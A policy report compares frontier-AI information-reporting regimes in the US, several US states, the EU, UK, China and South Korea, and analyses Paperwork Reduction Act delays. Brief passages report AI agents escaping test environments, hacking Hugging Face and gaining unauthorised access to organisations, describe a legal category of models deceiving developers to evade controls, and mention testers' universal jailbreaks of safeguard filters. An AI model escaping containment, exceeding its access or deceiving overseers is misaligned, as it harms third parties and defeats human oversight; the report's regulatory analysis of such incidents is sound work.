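California's SB 53 was the first state law aimed specifically at frontier AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

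California's *SB 53* covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the general threshold in Biden's order. It places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and publish a report on each new frontier model when they release it. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set.

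SB 53 is one of the few laws that cover models a company uses only in-house, but it does not specify what a developer must disclose about them, as Charnock and colleagues point out. A company could send a short statement that it had assessed the risk and found it acceptable, without explaining how long its models work unsupervised or who checks the changes the models make to the training process.

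Developers also have to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The definition covers:

- theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to model weights, if it causes death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
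- loss of control of a model, if it causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

This definition probably leaves out most of the incidents that worried officials in 2026. Nobody appears to have been hurt by the false tip to the Philadelphia police, or by the AI agents that broke into other organisations' computers during tests that summer, so a developer could argue that it had no duty to tell California about any of these incidents.

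Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from California's public-records law. To protect trade secrets or security, developers can redact the documents they publish, but they must describe what they removed and keep the full version for five years. A violation can cost a large developer up to $1 million, and only the state's attorney general can sue.

Outsiders can check a developer's conduct against the framework it has published. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model without safeguards it had promised in its own framework. OpenAI disputed this. The episode suggests that published frameworks can lead to complaints even when no state official has asked the developer for information.

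The frameworks are also the part of SB 53 most open to a First Amendment challenge, and the confidential reports would be easier to defend. In its framework, a company has to explain which risks it considers serious and how it decides whether they are acceptable. It could argue that this is like the opinions on hate speech and disinformation that X objected to giving.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to publish frameworks much like California's and report safety incidents within 72 hours, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), which compares several countries' rules. New York has already opened registration for these developers (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). Fines reach $1 million for a first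 violation and $3 million for later ones.

Registration should give New York a list of the companies it oversees. BIS had no such list in 2024, when it could say only that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds. New York has also assigned the work to a new office in its Department of Financial Services. The department already supervises banks and insurers, so it has experience examining companies and keeping their information confidential.

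The 72-hour deadline is 12 days shorter than California's, but neither deadline helps until the developer knows what has happened. In the Philadelphia case, Anthropic took about two months to find out.

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Audits could reveal whether a developer follows its own framework. Without them, the other two states would learn this mainly from the developer, its employees or the press. Audits also let a state use expertise it could not afford to hire. But if developers choose and pay their auditors, as companies usually do with accountants, the auditors will have a reason to be lenient.

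None of the three states needs a clearance like the federal one to collect these reports. State rulemaking laws can slow an agency that writes new regulations, but the legislatures put the main duties directly into the statutes. Developers in California had to report to the state from the day SB 53 took effect.

### What federal agencies can see, and federal pre-emption

Federal agencies can see part of what the states receive. SB 53 lets California's emergency office or attorney general pass incident reports to the federal government after considering the risks to trade secrets and national security. The sharing clause does not mention the summaries about internal models, which a separate provision restricts to officials with a specific need to know.

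The PRA would hardly restrict this sharing. If BIS asked California, New York and Illinois for copies of the incident reports they held, it would be questioning only three respondents, fewer than the ten that trigger the PRA. It would probably need clearance if it had the states ask ten developers new questions, because the PRA also applies when an agency sponsors someone else's collection. Federal officials can therefore copy the states' information more easily than they can collect their own, but they get only what state law requires.

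SB 53 also lets California accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard for incident reporting in place of its own. A developer could then meet both state and federal reporting requirements by sending one report to a federal agency.

In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump tried to remove state AI laws. He created a Justice Department task force to sue states and asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a disclosure standard that would override state laws. But an executive order cannot cancel a state statute, and Zhang and colleagues note that generally only an act of Congress can. The Senate had voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, and Congress had still not overridden these laws by early December 2026.

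The task force could argue in court that the state laws burden interstate commerce too heavily or conflict with federal law. The second argument is hard to make while no federal statute requires frontier developers to report. The communications commission's claim is also doubtful, because Congress gave it authority over communications, not over training AI models.

### How the EU asks a question

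The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, according to the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, including American and Chinese companies. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", a risk of large-scale harm. This threshold is a tenth of the one in Biden's order and SB 53. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the EU threshold, or of learning that it will.

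Developers of these models have to test them, reduce systemic risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, which companies can use to show that they comply, sets reporting deadlines of two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for serious cybersecurity breaches. Zhang and colleagues point out that reporting an incident under the code is not an admission of wrongdoing. This partly addresses the concern that candid reports will be used as evidence against the companies that file them, but regulators can still investigate what companies report.

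Suppose the Commission wants to know how a developer keeps its models contained during security tests. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, can first discuss the matter with the company in a "structured dialogue", but it does not have to. The Commission can then demand the documents that the Act requires the company to keep, along with anything else it needs to assess compliance. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, its request must include:

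- the legal basis and purpose
- the information required
- the deadline
- the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers

The procedure involves no public notice, burden estimate or approval by a separate office, and the Act sets no minimum number of days for an answer. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, requires the Commission to consider all relevant facts and interests when it sets a deadline. A company can get an extension if it gives good reasons before the deadline.

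Questions asked under the EU's AI Act, like those asked under section 705 of the Defense Production Act, must serve the purposes of the statute. The clearest advantage of a law written for AI is that questions about AI are easier to justify. The AI Act's purposes include preventing developers from losing control of their models, so a question about containment plainly qualifies, whereas BIS would have to explain how the same question relates to national defence.

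### From an evaluation to a fine

If the developer's answers are not enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92 of the EU AI Act. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a formal alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission then sends the developer a request for access that states the reasons and sets a deadline.

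The European Commission can ask for much more access than the American testing agreements provide, under which each developer decides what to offer. It can ask for the model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure it runs on, and for the same access that the company's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do, which would help keep test questions secret so that the developer could not train later models to pass them.

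The Commission can appoint outside experts to run the evaluation. It must check their independence by looking at their contracts with the developer or its competitors over at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object to an expert, which protects it from a rival's consultant but could also cause arguments over who is qualified, since many people who know how to test frontier models have worked with the companies that build them.

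If the evaluation raises a serious and well-supported concern about systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, it can also require a developer to restrict a model's sale, withdraw the model from the market or recall it. The developer can offer commitments instead, and the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. In urgent cases the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings.

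The EU can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Article 101* applies this maximum to ignoring a request for information or giving misleading answers, as well as to breaking the Act's other rules. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million for refusing to answer. The maximum fine for refusing to answer a BIS survey is $10,000, though section 705 also allows a prison sentence. The EU needs to prove only negligence, not a wilful refusal.

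Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to respond. The response can be up to 50 pages long, not counting evidence. The company can see the documents the findings rely on, with other companies' secrets redacted. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can generally see the full file under strict conditions.

The company can also appeal to the EU's courts, which can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. The possibility of an increase may discourage weak appeals. An appeal does not automatically suspend the Commission's decision, so a developer that wants a delay has to persuade a judge to grant one, much as a company seeking an injunction in the United States does.

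### The EU's first requests

The Commission could enforce these rules from 2 August 2026. On 26 August, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received information requests. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, this was the first use of the new powers. A Commission spokesman said that most of the questions concerned safety and copyright, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

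An American agency sending one questionnaire to 30 companies would have needed clearance, which usually takes six to nine months. The comparison somewhat favors the EU, though, because developers' duties under the Act had begun in August 2025, which gave the AI Office a year to prepare. During that year the Commission planned to rely on alerts from the scientific panel (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*).

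In May 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), OpenAI did not submit the report that the Act already required. The Commission could not yet fine OpenAI for failing to report.

The more serious case involves incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July. An OpenAI agent had escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient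 and sent formal requests. The companies replied to those requests.

That is decent evidence that the power to compel answers can produce more information than voluntary cooperation. It is unclear how much more, because the replies are confidential. The Commission also has not named the 30-odd companies that received the August requests.

On 6 December, more than four months after the companies disclosed the incidents, the Commission was still assessing their replies. Stanciuc (2026), citing Bloomberg's sources, reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission might open formal proceedings that month or in January. The FTC had sent compulsory demands to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October, the day the European requests became public. The United States therefore demanded information from the same two companies at about the same time without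 an AI statute, although its demands had to concern harm to consumers.

The EU had also used an older law, the Digital Services Act, to ask about AI. The act covers large online platforms, and on 14 March 2024 the Commission used it to question Microsoft about generative AI in its Bing search engine. In May the Commission made the request binding, according to the European Commission's *Commission compels Microsoft to provide information under the Digital Services Act* (2024). Microsoft had until 27 May to respond, 74 days after the first request. Like the FTC's studies, the inquiry concerned a product that the public was already using. The act would not have covered an unreleased model.

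### What slows or limits the EU

Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers unreleased models. Its definition of a general-purpose AI model (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. The Act separately excludes testing before release unless it takes place "in real world conditions". An agent that attacks a real company has acted in the real world, but its developer can argue that it did not intend to test the agent there.

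The Commission told Soares that developers' duties last from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. One argument for this reading is that the AI Act expects developers to assess risks before they release a model. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, described the Act to Soares as product legislation, focused on when a product enters the market. On that view, a company that never sells a model may have no duties under the Act for that model.

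The Commission has a good argument where a company already sells similar models in Europe, because an escape during testing may show that the company's system for assessing risk is inadequate. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg much the same. The argument is weaker for a model that a developer keeps permanently in-house, which is the kind SB 53's quarterly summaries are meant to cover. The exemption probably limits the Commission's power to impose fines more than its power to ask questions, since it may need some facts about a test to decide whether the Act applies.

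The Commission must also act proportionately. The access that evaluators request must suit the purpose of the evaluation, and a fine must reflect the violation's seriousness and duration. These standards serve some of the same purposes as the PRA, but the Commission applies them to its own requests, and a court reviews compliance only if a company complains. Nobody outside the Commission checks for duplicate or badly worded questions before companies receive them. A small company may simply answer questions that one with good lawyers could challenge.

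The Commission's confidentiality rules protect trade secrets fairly well, but they also slow cases in which one company's documents are evidence against another. The Commission may require companies to mark each business secret and justify the claim, and it can treat unmarked material as public. If it disagrees with a claim, it has to give the company a week to object before disclosing the information. If it rejects the objection, it has to wait at least another week.

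Staffing may be the tightest practical limit on enforcement. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the powers took effect. The August requests alone went to nearly as many companies as the unit had staff. Earlier figures in Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* were similar. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the office has the legal powers it needs but that the Commission must give it resources, technical expertise and political backing. In October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) also described criticism that enforcement was slow and under-resourced.

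The EU has removed two obstacles that American agencies face, the lack of authority to collect information and the need for prior clearance. It can send questions within weeks. Two other possible causes of weak oversight remain: the EU has few people to read the answers, and political leaders decide how hard to press developers.

### The United Kingdom

Britain relies mainly on voluntary testing. Its AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, tests frontier models under agreements with developers, as CAISI does in the United States. Anthropic and OpenAI gave both bodies non-public versions of the filters that block dangerous requests, and the testers found several ways around them. Charnock and colleagues report that these included "universal jailbreaks", prompts that defeat a safeguard across many kinds of question. The companies used the findings to strengthen the filters.

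The developers did not know about those flaws, so a questionnaire would not have uncovered them. But the institute still cannot make a company hand over a model, an incident report or a safety assessment, even though the British government promised in July 2024 to legislate on the most powerful models.

British regulators can compel information under other laws. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can issue information notices under the Online Safety Act of 2023 and fine companies that don't comply up to £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide revenue. In January 2026 it opened an investigation into X over sexualised images that the Grok chatbot had produced. The data-protection and competition authorities have similar powers, and the government can demand information about investments in AI companies on national security grounds. None of them needs a central paperwork office to approve its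 requests for information.

Like the FTC, each UK regulator can ask only about its own subject. Ofcom can find out how a chatbot spreads illegal images, but it would struggle to justify questions about a research model that has no users. Paperwork law restricts information collection even less in the UK than in the United States, but there is a similar gap in what officials can demand.

### China

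Before releasing a model in China, a provider whose public service could influence opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China. Interim measures that took effect in August 2023 set this requirement. According to Zhang and colleagues, the provider must show that its model upholds "core socialist values", avoids discrimination, respects individual rights and is adequately transparent and reliable. Officials can also ask for the sources, size and type of the training data and an explanation of how the model works, but they must keep trade secrets confidential.

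Chinese authorities had registered 346 generative AI services by the end of March 2025. A company that wants Chinese customers cannot realistically refuse to answer, because the government can keep its service off the market. But the company files the paperwork itself, so officials depend partly on its honesty, as they do elsewhere.

Most of the assessment concerns content. A national standard from 2025 lists 31 kinds of risk in areas such as illegal content, discrimination and unfair commercial practices. Zhang and colleagues, who want China to require tests for catastrophic risks, say that current rules mainly address content and security harms. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability but has not published the results. Officials who read hundreds of filings could therefore know much more about what chatbots say on politics than about whether a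 model might help someone build a weapon.

The interim measures also leave out models that a company develops but does not offer to the public. A Chinese lab could use a powerful model in its own research for months before it had to register anything. China requires operators of critical infrastructure to report cybersecurity incidents within one hour, and ordinary network operators within four. But these rules apply to network security in general and would not cover every alarming test result.

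### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act passed in December 2024 and took effect on 22 January 2026. It places extra duties on developers of systems trained with at least 10^26 operations, the same threshold California uses. These developers must identify and reduce risks throughout a system's life, set up a process for managing safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

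The ministry can also investigate if it suspects a violation or receives a complaint. It can order a company to supply documents and can send officials to inspect its offices. Large foreign companies must appoint a representative in Korea whom the ministry can contact. Under a separate law on administrative investigations, agencies must request no more than they need and normally give seven days' written notice. The PRA is a similarly general restraint on US agencies, but it requires months of procedure rather than a week's notice.

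The Act's penalties are small, with a maximum fine of 30 million won (about $20,000) for offences such as disobeying an order to correct a violation. The government also promised a grace period of at least a year before fining anyone. Until 2027 at the earliest, developers risk little under the Act beyond bad publicity and difficult relations with the ministry.

### Whether a targeted statute was faster

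The United States went from its first political decision to its first compulsory questions much faster under an old statute than the European Union did under a new one. BIS surveyed frontier developers 88 days after Biden's order, using powers from 1950 and a clearance it already held. The Commission sent its first requests five years and four months after it proposed the AI Act in April 2021.

Only part of that time should count against the EU's information powers, because the original proposal did not cover general-purpose models. The European Parliament adopted its version of the rules for those models in June 2023, and the first requests still took more than three years from that date. Two of those years came after the Act entered into force, because legislators chose to phase in the duties and then the powers.

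California's SB 53 took effect 359 days after its introduction. A senator introduced it on 7 January 2025 and the governor signed it on 29 September, according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. BIS did not finish its rule in the 448 days between Biden's order and the order's revocation. Counting from February 2024, when SB 1047 was introduced, California took almost 23 months, but the resulting duty is still in force. By the same measure, New York will have needed about 22 months from its first bill.

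In 2023, China's interim measures took effect about four months after the public draft. No legislature had to vote on them, and companies had little opportunity to challenge them in court, so they are a poor guide to how fast a democracy could act.

Passing a new statute delays a government's first request for information, but later requests can be fast. The EU needed only 24 days once its powers began, though BIS might have moved as quickly under its existing clearance if it had a questionnaire ready. Governments differ more in what they may ask and how long their authority lasts. A president can quickly cancel an executive order, while SB 53 will stay in force until legislators repeal it, a court strikes it down or Congress overrides it.

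The table compares the laws as they stood in early December 2026. It leaves out Illinois, whose audits do not start until 2028.

| Jurisdiction | Legal basis | Prior clearance | Deadline to answer | Penalty | Confidentiality | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal | Section 705 survey | OIRA approval | Set in BIS's letter | Up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both | Yes, with a national defence exception | One survey of frontier developers, in 2024 |
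| California | SB 53 | None | 15 days for incidents, 24 hours if life is at risk; quarterly summaries | Up to $1 million per violation | Reports exempt from public-records law | In force since January 2026; developers publish frameworks |
| New York | RAISE Act | None | 72 hours for incidents | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Developers can redact published documents | Registration open; in force from January 2027 |
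| European Union | AI Act, Articles 91 to 93 and 101 | None for questions; AI Board consulted before evaluations | Set in each request | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Business secrets protected, with limited access for the accused company's outside advisers | Requests to more than 30 companies; formal proceedings possible soon |
| United Kingdom | Voluntary agreements; Online Safety Act and other laws | None | Agreed with the developer, or set in a notice | None for refusing tests; up to £18 million or 10% of revenue under the Online Safety Act | Terms of each agreement or statute | Tests of models and safeguards; investigation of X over Grok |
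| China | Interim measures of 2023 | None | Before public release | Loss of access to the market; fines under other laws | Officials must protect trade secrets | 346 services registered by March 2025 |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act | None; normally seven days' notice of an investigation | Set by the ministry | Up to 30 million won | General trade-secret law | In force since January 2026, with a grace period for fines |

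## How much of the delay comes from information-collection law, and how to reduce it

Regulators in Britain and the European Union lack much of the information they want, even though they do not need a central paperwork office to approve their questions. The Paperwork Reduction Act (PRA) could still be the main cause of delay in the United States. Delays would occur at different points if something else were the main cause, so past attempts to collect information can help show which explanation is right.

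| Main cause | Where the delay should appear |
|---|---|
| The PRA | Between finishing the questions and getting permission to ask them; exempt requests should move much faster |
| No clear statute | Before an agency starts, or in court; reports should follow soon after Congress acts |
| Political choice | At changes of government or policy, while the law stays the same |
| Unsettled definitions | Between the statute and the final rule, with most of the argument about who must report what |
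| Too few staff | Wherever the work needs skilled people, including after the answers arrive |

The causes can overlap. An understaffed agency takes longer to settle definitions, for example, and a government that dislikes a rule can leave the agency understaffed.

### A reporting law with its own PRA exemption

The best test outside AI is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA). Congress passed it in 2022, after major attacks involving the software company SolarWinds and the Colonial Pipeline (SC Media, *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September*, 2026). Organisations that run critical infrastructure will have to report serious incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. These duties begin only when CISA's final rule takes effect.

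CIRCIA gave CISA clear authority in March 2022, so a lack of authority cannot explain any delay after that. Congress also exempted the reporting requirement from PRA clearance. Under 6 U.S.C. § 681b(f), the PRA's public notices, OIRA approval and practical utility test do not apply to "any action to carry out" the requirement. CISA still had not started collecting reports by November 2026, which suggests that neither the PRA nor missing authority was the main obstacle.

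| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 March 2022 | CIRCIA becomes law |
| 15 March 2024 | Deadline for the proposed rule |
| 4 April 2024 | CISA publishes the proposed rule |
| 15 August 2025 | The government's regulatory agenda gives May 2026 as the new date for the final rule |
| 4 October 2025 | Statutory deadline for the final rule |
| 13 February 2026 | CISA announces town halls to hear more views |
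| 3 July 2026 | A new agenda moves the date to September |
| 1 October 2026 | The final rule goes to the White House for review |

The White House was still reviewing the rule on 10 November, 13 months after the deadline, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). By then the law was more than four and a half years old.

Congress gave CISA 24 months to propose a rule and another 18 months to finish it. Those deadlines allowed for 1,279 of the 1,661 days between the law's enactment and the rule's arrival at the White House, or about three quarters. CISA overran by the remaining 382 days, nearly all of them after it had published the proposal.

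The stated reasons for the overrun mostly concern what the rule should cover. Mascellino reports that many commenters had asked for a narrower scope, less burden and closer alignment with other federal rules. Bloomberg Government's *Cyber Agency Pushes Data Breach Reporting Final Rule to 2026* (2025) reported the first postponement, to May 2026. CISA then called the town halls to get advice on "refining the scope and burden" of the proposal, according to its notice, quoted in Mayer Brown (2026). Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026) reports that a lapse in the Department of Homeland Security's funding delayed those meetings until June. In late September, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says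 CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

Unsettled definitions would produce this pattern. Congress left CISA to define which organisations must report and which incidents count. CISA's cost estimate, in the Federal Register, shows why so many companies cared about those definitions. CISA expected the rule to cost industry about $1.4 billion over ten years. Only $79 million of that, or about 5.5 percent, was for filling in reports, with a typical report taking three hours. About 73 percent was for reading the rule, partly because some 12.9 million organisations might want to check whether it applied to them.

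An AI reporting rule would have much less of this problem, because with a threshold set in computing power, almost every company in the country would know that the rule didn't apply to it. But officials would still have to define an incident, and that could be harder for AI than for hacking. A company usually knows that an intruder should not be in its network, but it may be much less sure whether a model that ignored an instruction malfunctioned, misunderstood or deliberately got around a control.

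There is less evidence for the other two explanations, staffing and politics. In September 2026, CISA was about to fill hundreds of critical vacancies while it finalised the rule (Geller, 2026, *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*). Those vacancies may well have slowed the work, but their number alone does not show that the team writing this rule was understaffed. Politics probably mattered too. The Biden administration proposed the rule, and the Trump administration inherited it nine months before the deadline. The new administration kept the rule alive, unlike BIS's rule for AI developers, but asked industry again how to reduce its scope. That request was both a political choice and part of a dispute about definitions, so it does not help to separate those two explanations.

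Despite CIRCIA's exemption, OIRA still reviews the whole rule separately, which can take up to 90 days, according to Covington's *CISA town halls signal key cyber rule changes ahead* (2026). The review of a rule that arrived on 1 October could therefore last until 30 December. Companies can use the time to lobby. *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, published in October by the law firm Wiley, suggests that they ask for meetings to discuss duplicate reporting and the cost of compliance, subjects that PRA review is also supposed to address.

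CISA also has an incident form that is not exempt from the PRA. CISA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2024), the clearance notice published that October, explains that the form is separate from CIRCIA's reports. CISA released an expanded incident form on 9 November 2026, so companies could use it while the exempt CIRCIA rule was still at the White House. The comparison is imperfect because the form is mostly voluntary. Only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA for now, so CISA did not have to decide which companies to compel.

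### What the PRA adds to the delay

CIRCIA is a good test of whether the PRA delays rules, but it is much weaker evidence about surveys. The PRA's steps run alongside a rule's own comment period, so an exemption might save a month if the agency would have allowed only 30 days for comments without the PRA, and nothing if it would have allowed 60 anyway. Even a month is trivial compared with the 42 months that Congress gave CISA for the rule.

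The PRA is the only law that requires an agency to wait before sending out a survey that isn't part of a rule. Clearance takes at least about 98 days and typically six to nine months, though the agency would need some of that time for drafting and internal review anyway. The PRA itself probably adds three to six months to a new survey of frontier developers, and close to nothing once an agency has a suitable generic clearance.

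Officials who face a wait that long may decide not to ask at all, and this could be the PRA's largest effect on oversight. But the need for clearance does not explain why federal agencies have made no public attempt to revive compulsory reports since January 2025, because BIS took steps to renew the clearance it had used in 2024.

### Exempting AI reports from clearance

Congress could copy CIRCIA's exemption into an AI law. An agency could then send out a questionnaire the day it was finished, which would save at least 98 days on each new survey. The agency could also change its questions each quarter without getting OIRA's approval again. For a regular survey, this might matter more than the time saved at the start, because questions about last year's models may be useless for this year's.

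Such exemptions are common. Mechanick (2025), in *Don't just poke holes in the PRA*, counted 56 bills containing one between 2013 and 2018, of which eight (14 percent) became law. Between 2019 and 2024 there were 241, of which 16 (7 percent) became law. The sponsors ranged from Chip Roy, a conservative Republican, to Elizabeth Warren, a progressive Democrat, so an exemption for AI would not have to be partisan.

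CIRCIA's exemption lists the PRA sections on clearance but omits section 3512, which protects people who ignore a form without a valid control number. A company could therefore argue that it need not answer an uncleared form, even though Congress had excused the agency from clearing it. CISA would presumably reply that it cannot need a number from a process that does not apply. Courts have also rejected this defence where a statute itself imposes the duty to provide the information. An AI law could avoid the argument by including section 3512 in its exemption.

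Mechanick opposes more exemptions. Nobody keeps a central list of exempt collections, so OIRA cannot tell when two agencies are asking for nearly the same information. A federal commission found in 1977 that agencies rarely asked for identical information more than once but often asked for nearly identical data in different formats. One set of health funding rules required information that overlapped by 50 to 75 percent with what the same bureau already had.

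Frontier developers have good reason to worry about overlapping reporting requirements, since they already answer to several states, the European Commission and the FTC, and the White House task force wants its own reports. CIRCIA includes a partial remedy that an AI law could borrow. A company does not have to report an incident to CISA if it must give another federal agency substantially similar information within a similar timeframe and the two agencies have agreed to share it. Because this exception covers only reports to federal agencies, a report to California would not count.

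### Reforming the PRA for every agency

Mechanick would rather change the PRA itself. *How to Fix the Paperwork Reduction Act* proposes replacing the two comment periods with a single 30-day period and letting approvals last five years instead of three. OMB could waive comments for the same reasons an agency can skip them when making a rule, and approvals granted this way would no longer expire after 180 days.

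The proposed changes would cut the fastest lawful clearance of a new survey of developers from 98 days to about 35. Mechanick hopes the typical time will fall from nine months to one or two, but this depends on agencies cutting their own layers of review. If they kept those layers, a clearance that now takes six to nine months would still take roughly four to seven. Making approvals last longer could also reduce the number of requests that OIRA handles by up to 40 percent, which would leave its staff more time for difficult ones such as a survey of AI companies.

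Stuart Buck of the Good Science Project, which works on research policy, would go further and apply the PRA only to questions put to 1,000 or more people. Buck argues that there is no empirical evidence that the benefits of PRA review exceed its costs. Most of Buck's examples are harmless requests, such as a voluntary survey asking ten people which of two web pages is easier to read.

A threshold of 1,000 respondents would completely exempt questions to frontier AI developers, provided OMB also dropped its special treatment of questions to a whole industry. But the number of respondents is a poor guide to how much each has at stake. Commerce could demand trade secrets from every frontier developer without review, while the Energy Department's planned survey of 1,400 data centres would still need clearance.

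Buck also suggests exempting voluntary questions, which would let the White House task force send out a standard form for near-misses without waiting. OIRA officials have objected that the public often mistakes voluntary surveys for compulsory ones, but this objection is weak here because frontier developers have lawyers who know the difference. A stronger objection is that a company may not feel free to refuse a request from a government that controls its export licences.

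Shapiro proposes that OMB let agencies approve their own information collections below 100,000 burden hours, unless the collections raise novel legal, policy or methodological issues. Buck endorses the proposal, which would need no new law if Shapiro is right about OMB's powers. BIS's 2024 rule, at 5,000 hours a year, was far below that limit. But a compulsory AI survey would probably raise novel issues, so OIRA would still review it.

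### What companies would lose without review

Some critics think the PRA is too weak. The Cicero Institute's *Restoring the Lost Promise of a Paperwork Budget* points out that the federal paperwork burden had grown by more than 125 percent in 30 years. OIRA rejected over 4 percent of requests in President Reagan's first term but only 0.04 percent in President Trump's. The institute thinks the equivalent of five people or fewer were reviewing requests for the whole government. It wants each agency to have a fixed budget of paperwork hours it can impose on the public.

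The rejection rate understates the effect of review, because agencies withdraw about another 2 percent of requests and OIRA changes others. Still, the figures suggest that OIRA seldom stops an agency from collecting information it badly wants. A budget of hours would not protect frontier developers much either, because an AI survey uses few hours and companies fear losing their secrets.

Review is more valuable as a check on questions that an agency asks for political reasons, although public notice is a stronger check on these than OIRA is. OIRA can stop an agency acting alone, but it is unlikely to stop a demand that the President wants. For example, OMB approved the Education Department's survey on college admissions, but a court later faulted how the department handled public objections.

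A full exemption for AI surveys would remove that safeguard along with the delay. Congress could keep most of it by exempting the surveys from OIRA's approval while still requiring the agency to publish its questions and answer comments within a few weeks. This would delay the agency by about a month and give companies a record to use in court.

Small companies complain that a form that takes 80 hours burdens them more than it burdens Google, because they have fewer people to fill it in. CISA's proposal would exempt many smaller firms, with limits that vary by industry from 100 to 1,500 employees, according to the Congressional Research Service's *CIRCIA*. In AI, thresholds based on revenue or computing power exempt smaller developers in the same way. A company that can pay for one of the world's largest training runs can presumably pay staff for a few hundred hours of paperwork. The complaint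 deserves more weight when applied to audits and compulsory testing, which would cost far more.

The hardest objection to answer is that the government might leak what it collects. A database describing how every leading developer guards its model weights would be a valuable target for a foreign intelligence service. CIRCIA, codified in Title 6 of the U.S. Code, is a model for legal protection. It lets companies designate their reports as proprietary and exempts the reports from public-records laws. It also restricts governments from using information obtained solely from these reports to regulate the company that submitted them.

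CIRCIA is less convincing on security. It requires CISA to store reports at least to the federal standard for "moderate impact" systems, but detailed accounts of a frontier developer's defences probably belong under the higher standard for systems whose failure could be catastrophic. Under stricter storage, fewer officials could read the reports and analysis would slow down. An agency could reduce the risk with smaller drawbacks by leaving out questions whose answers would help a thief, or by reading the most sensitive records at the company's offices.

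### Changes that keep OIRA's review

The quickest remedy is for the Commerce Department to apply for a generic clearance for AI surveys, which does not require action by Congress. After going through the full process once, the department could start each survey about 12 weeks sooner than under the fastest ordinary clearance. It would need to spend some staff time now and renew the clearance every three years.

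A clearance held by CAISI could cover voluntary questions about safety tests and incidents, which BIS's existing clearance for defence surveys does not. Such questions would fit OIRA's usual conditions better than a compulsory survey does, though OIRA might still find the subject too controversial. Companies could also complain that they were able to comment only on a general description, months before seeing the actual questions.

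Agencies would also have to use the clearance. Buck reports that OIRA staff were surprised at how rarely agencies used generic clearances to test forms and websites. Jennifer Pahlka, a former deputy chief technology officer of the United States, told Buck that even the fast-track version can "spin up endless meetings and debates". Even so, this remedy would reduce delay the most for the effort required, because one application would remove most of the PRA's delay for later surveys.

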